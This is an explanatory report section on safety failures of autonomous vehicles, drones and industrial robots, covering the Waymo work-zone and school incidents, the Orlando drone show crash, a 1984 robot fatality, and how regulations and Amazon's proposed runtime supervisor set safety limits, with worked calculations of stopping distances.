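### Closed lanes, flooded roads and a hidden child

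Other failures in the same fleet had different causes. In April and May 2026, Waymo cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes, including seven cars on a single day near San Francisco. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software sometimes prioritised avoiding another hazard over staying out of the work zone, and sometimes did not recognise the zone. Changing the priorities solves the first problem but does not help the software recognise work zones.

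Waymo updated the software in June and began to resume freeway trips on 25 June. On 5 November three of its cars entered another work zone, on US Route 101. The next day one of its cars tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The company then suspended freeway rides in every market and said the work-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

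The regulator replaced a boundary that depended on recognising cones with one that depends on the type of road. This narrows the cars' operational design domain, and anyone can check whether a car is on a freeway. However, it also rules out every freeway trip, including the great majority that would never have encountered a work zone. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department will lift the restriction once Waymo demonstrates that its corrections are effective. The crash comparisons cannot show this, because they exclude freeways.

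The cars described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) were wrongly set to slow down without stopping when they detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road.

It is less clear what went wrong in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo car hit a girl who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near her school. She had minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's account that the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. Waymo's model predicts that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

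That comparison takes the approach speed as given. For the same braking over the same distance, the square of the speed falls by the same amount:

17² − 6² = 253, and √253 ≈ 15.9

So a car approaching at a little under 16 mph would have stopped at about the point of contact. This estimate is rough because the girl would have been in a slightly different place by then. But it suggests that whether the car hit her depended on a difference of one or two miles per hour in the speed the software allowed beside a parked vehicle. NHTSA is examining how the software is meant to behave near schools, including whether it keeps to posted speed limits. Until NHTSA reports, nobody outside the company can tell whether the software had a lower limit near schools, or what that limit was.

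### The Orlando drone show

On 21 December 2024, several drones fell from a light show at Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, and one hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* classes his injuries as serious. The show used about 500 drones, each weighing 2.18 pounds (about 1 kg), according to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB report into Orlando drone accident finds multiple errors*. Drones in such shows fly planned paths, so this case tests a swarm's boundary, not a learned controller.

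Five minutes before the Lake Eola drone show in Orlando, five drones failed to accept their launch data. WDBO's *NTSB report reveals what led to Lake Eola drone show mishap* describes how the operator, Sky Elements, restarted the fleet, which seemed to solve the problem. But a file of launch parameters had not reached the drones, and DroneXL (2025) reports that the show's position was also out of line by 7 degrees. The margin of the geofence, the virtual boundary around the flying area, had grown from 1 m to 5 m (iHeart, *NTSB Out With Report On Orlando Holiday Drone Crash*, 2025). These changes brought the show too close to the audience, and the wider margin left spectators exposed once drones began to collide.

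If the whole show had rotated 7 degrees about one point, a drone 50 m from that point would have been 6 m from its intended place, which is more than the wider margin and six times the narrower one.

The drones had a geofence, but people had set it wrongly for that site. A drone can stay inside its geofence and still fly over the crowd if the fence is in the wrong place. The barrier functions described earlier would not have corrected this, because they keep robots away from one another and from obstacles with known positions. To protect spectators, someone has to compare the boundary stored in the drones with the audience's actual position.

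A program could make this check before take-off. It would read back the file each drone holds, draw the resulting flight area on a surveyed map, and block the launch if any part of the area was too close to the crowd. The improvements that iHeart lists from Sky Elements (more preparation time, an on-call system to verify procedures, and more training) all depend on people noticing a mistake in the last minutes before a show. The NTSB's findings are preliminary and did not yet include recommendations.

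### The operator and the steel pole

*Request for Assistance in Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots*, published in 1984 by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), describes the clearest industrial case. A 34-year-old man who ran an automated die-casting system entered the robot's working area while it was running. He died after the back of the robot pinned him against a steel pole, a safety device that kept the arm from swinging too far. He had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks before the accident.

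The pole limited the arm's movement as intended, but it also created a place where the robot could crush someone. The designers had not set a minimum gap between the robot and fixed objects. The instruction to stay out of the area was clear, but no device stopped the robot if someone entered. NIOSH recommended gates that stop the robot when opened, back-up sensors, and barriers that keep people out of the gaps between a robot and nearby posts.

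The missing limit would be more dangerous with a learned controller. A worker can learn the path of an arm that repeats one movement, but an arm that takes a new path each time could close any gap within its reach.

### What approval now asks for

Regulators ask for tests, an argument that the risk is acceptable and, increasingly, reports from vehicles and machines in use. They rarely ask to read the learned controller itself. UN Regulation 157 is unusual because it also specifies some of the safety boundaries. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads, at first up to 60 km/h and, after an amendment, up to 130 km/h. At 60 km/h the car must stay at least 26.7 m, or 1.6 seconds, behind the vehicle ahead. With the braking values from the earlier worked example, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety would require about 19 m or 33 m at that speed.

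The regulation also states when a car must avoid hitting another that cuts in front of it. If v is the speed at which the gap is closing, in metres per second, it must do so whenever the time to collision is longer than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

The first term is the time to collision at which braking at 6 m/s² is just enough to avoid a crash. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds. Both rules apply whatever software drives the car, and testers can check them on a track. They cover only a few situations, though, so a system can satisfy both and still illegally pass a stopped school bus.

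The UN has also drafted a regulation for automated driving systems in general, and its forum on vehicle rules plans to vote on it in June 2026. The draft relies less on fixed distances. Manufacturers would need a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence), an audited safety management system, tests, and monitoring of vehicles on the road.

Two standards describe what such an argument should contain. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a malfunction, such as when a camera works as designed but does not recognise a work zone. Developers who follow it identify hazardous scenarios, reduce the risk in the known ones and search for unknown ones. UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product must cover, but sets no minimum level of driving performance. IEEE 2846, described earlier, adds the assumptions about other road users. A developer could meet all three standards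 while keeping all of its thresholds confidential.

Factory rules are more specific. ISO 10218:2025 requires robot makers to supply stopping times and distances, so installers can check one of the main assumptions behind an arm's separation distance.

Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, manufacturers need an outside body to assess any safety component with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The regulation also requires a self-evolving control system to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, which amounts to a safety envelope fixed in advance. It is debatable whether "self-evolving" includes a network that stops learning before the machine goes on sale. A narrow reading would exclude most of the trained controllers described so far.

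### Amazon's proposed supervisor

Amazon has published a design for mobile warehouse robots that puts readable limits around a learned perception system. Negri (2026), in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, presented it at a workshop at MIT in March 2026. He heads robotics safety at Amazon Robotics. The robots carry goods at up to 2 m/s among people, and use a neural network to combine laser and camera data. The design sets these limits:

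- The robot must always be further from a person than its braking distance.
- Within 2 m of a person, it may move at no more than 1 m/s.
- Within 1 m, it may move at no more than 0.5 m/s.

Negri derived the limits and further requirements by analysing how the system could cause harm even when every part works as designed. In one scenario, the network fails to recognise staff in yellow vests because its training data contained none. In another, a gradual change in lighting reduces its accuracy from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months without triggering an alarm.

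The proposed Runtime Safety Supervisor sits above the navigation software. The slides abbreviate it as RSS, but it is unrelated to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One part monitors for unfamiliar inputs, failing sensors and delays, another predicts risk a short time ahead, and a third changes the robot's operating mode, slows it or stops it. When the supervisor detects unfamiliar input, it must slow the robot to 0.5 m/s within two seconds, during which a robot at full speed could travel almost 4 m.

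Because the limits are readable, outsiders can compare them with the separation distance for robot arms. A robot moving at 2 m/s that takes 0.15 s to react and then brakes at 2 m/s², a value invented for this example, stops after 1.3 m and 1.15 s. A person walking towards it covers 1.84 m in that time. They must therefore start a little over 3.1 m apart to avoid contact, but the proposal permits full speed until they are 2 m apart. For 2 m to be enough, the robot would have to brake at about 3.6 m/s². The comparison shows that the braking-distance rule leaves out the person's movement. It doesn't prove a violation, because driverless trucks have their own standard, ISO 3691-4.

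Negri lists the analysis, design and simulations as under way, and a 30-day pilot with 10 robots and a six-month trial with 120 as "to be scheduled". Other slides nevertheless state that the design satisfies all eight safety requirements and that preliminary validation shows it is feasible, but they give no test results. They also state that the existing robot sends a stop command within 100 ms in 95% of cases, although in one of their scenarios the delay rises from 22 to 180 ms as the fleet grows.

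Some of the targets are lenient for a safety function. The perception system has to detect at least 98% of hazards in 50,000 scenarios, so it could miss 1,000 and still pass. The supervisor's interventions have to succeed at least 95% of the time.

The planned trials would also be small compared with the intended fleet. If the 10 robots run day and night for 30 days without injuring anyone, the 3/n limit puts the injury rate below about one per 2,400 robot-hours. Six injury-free months with 120 robots would lower that to one per 175,000. Negri writes of more than a million robots, which at that rate could still injure more than 130 people a day if they ran around the clock. The trials could show whether the supervisor detects people, sends its commands on time and slows the robots as designed, but showing that injuries are rare would take a much longer record, collected after the robots are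 in service.
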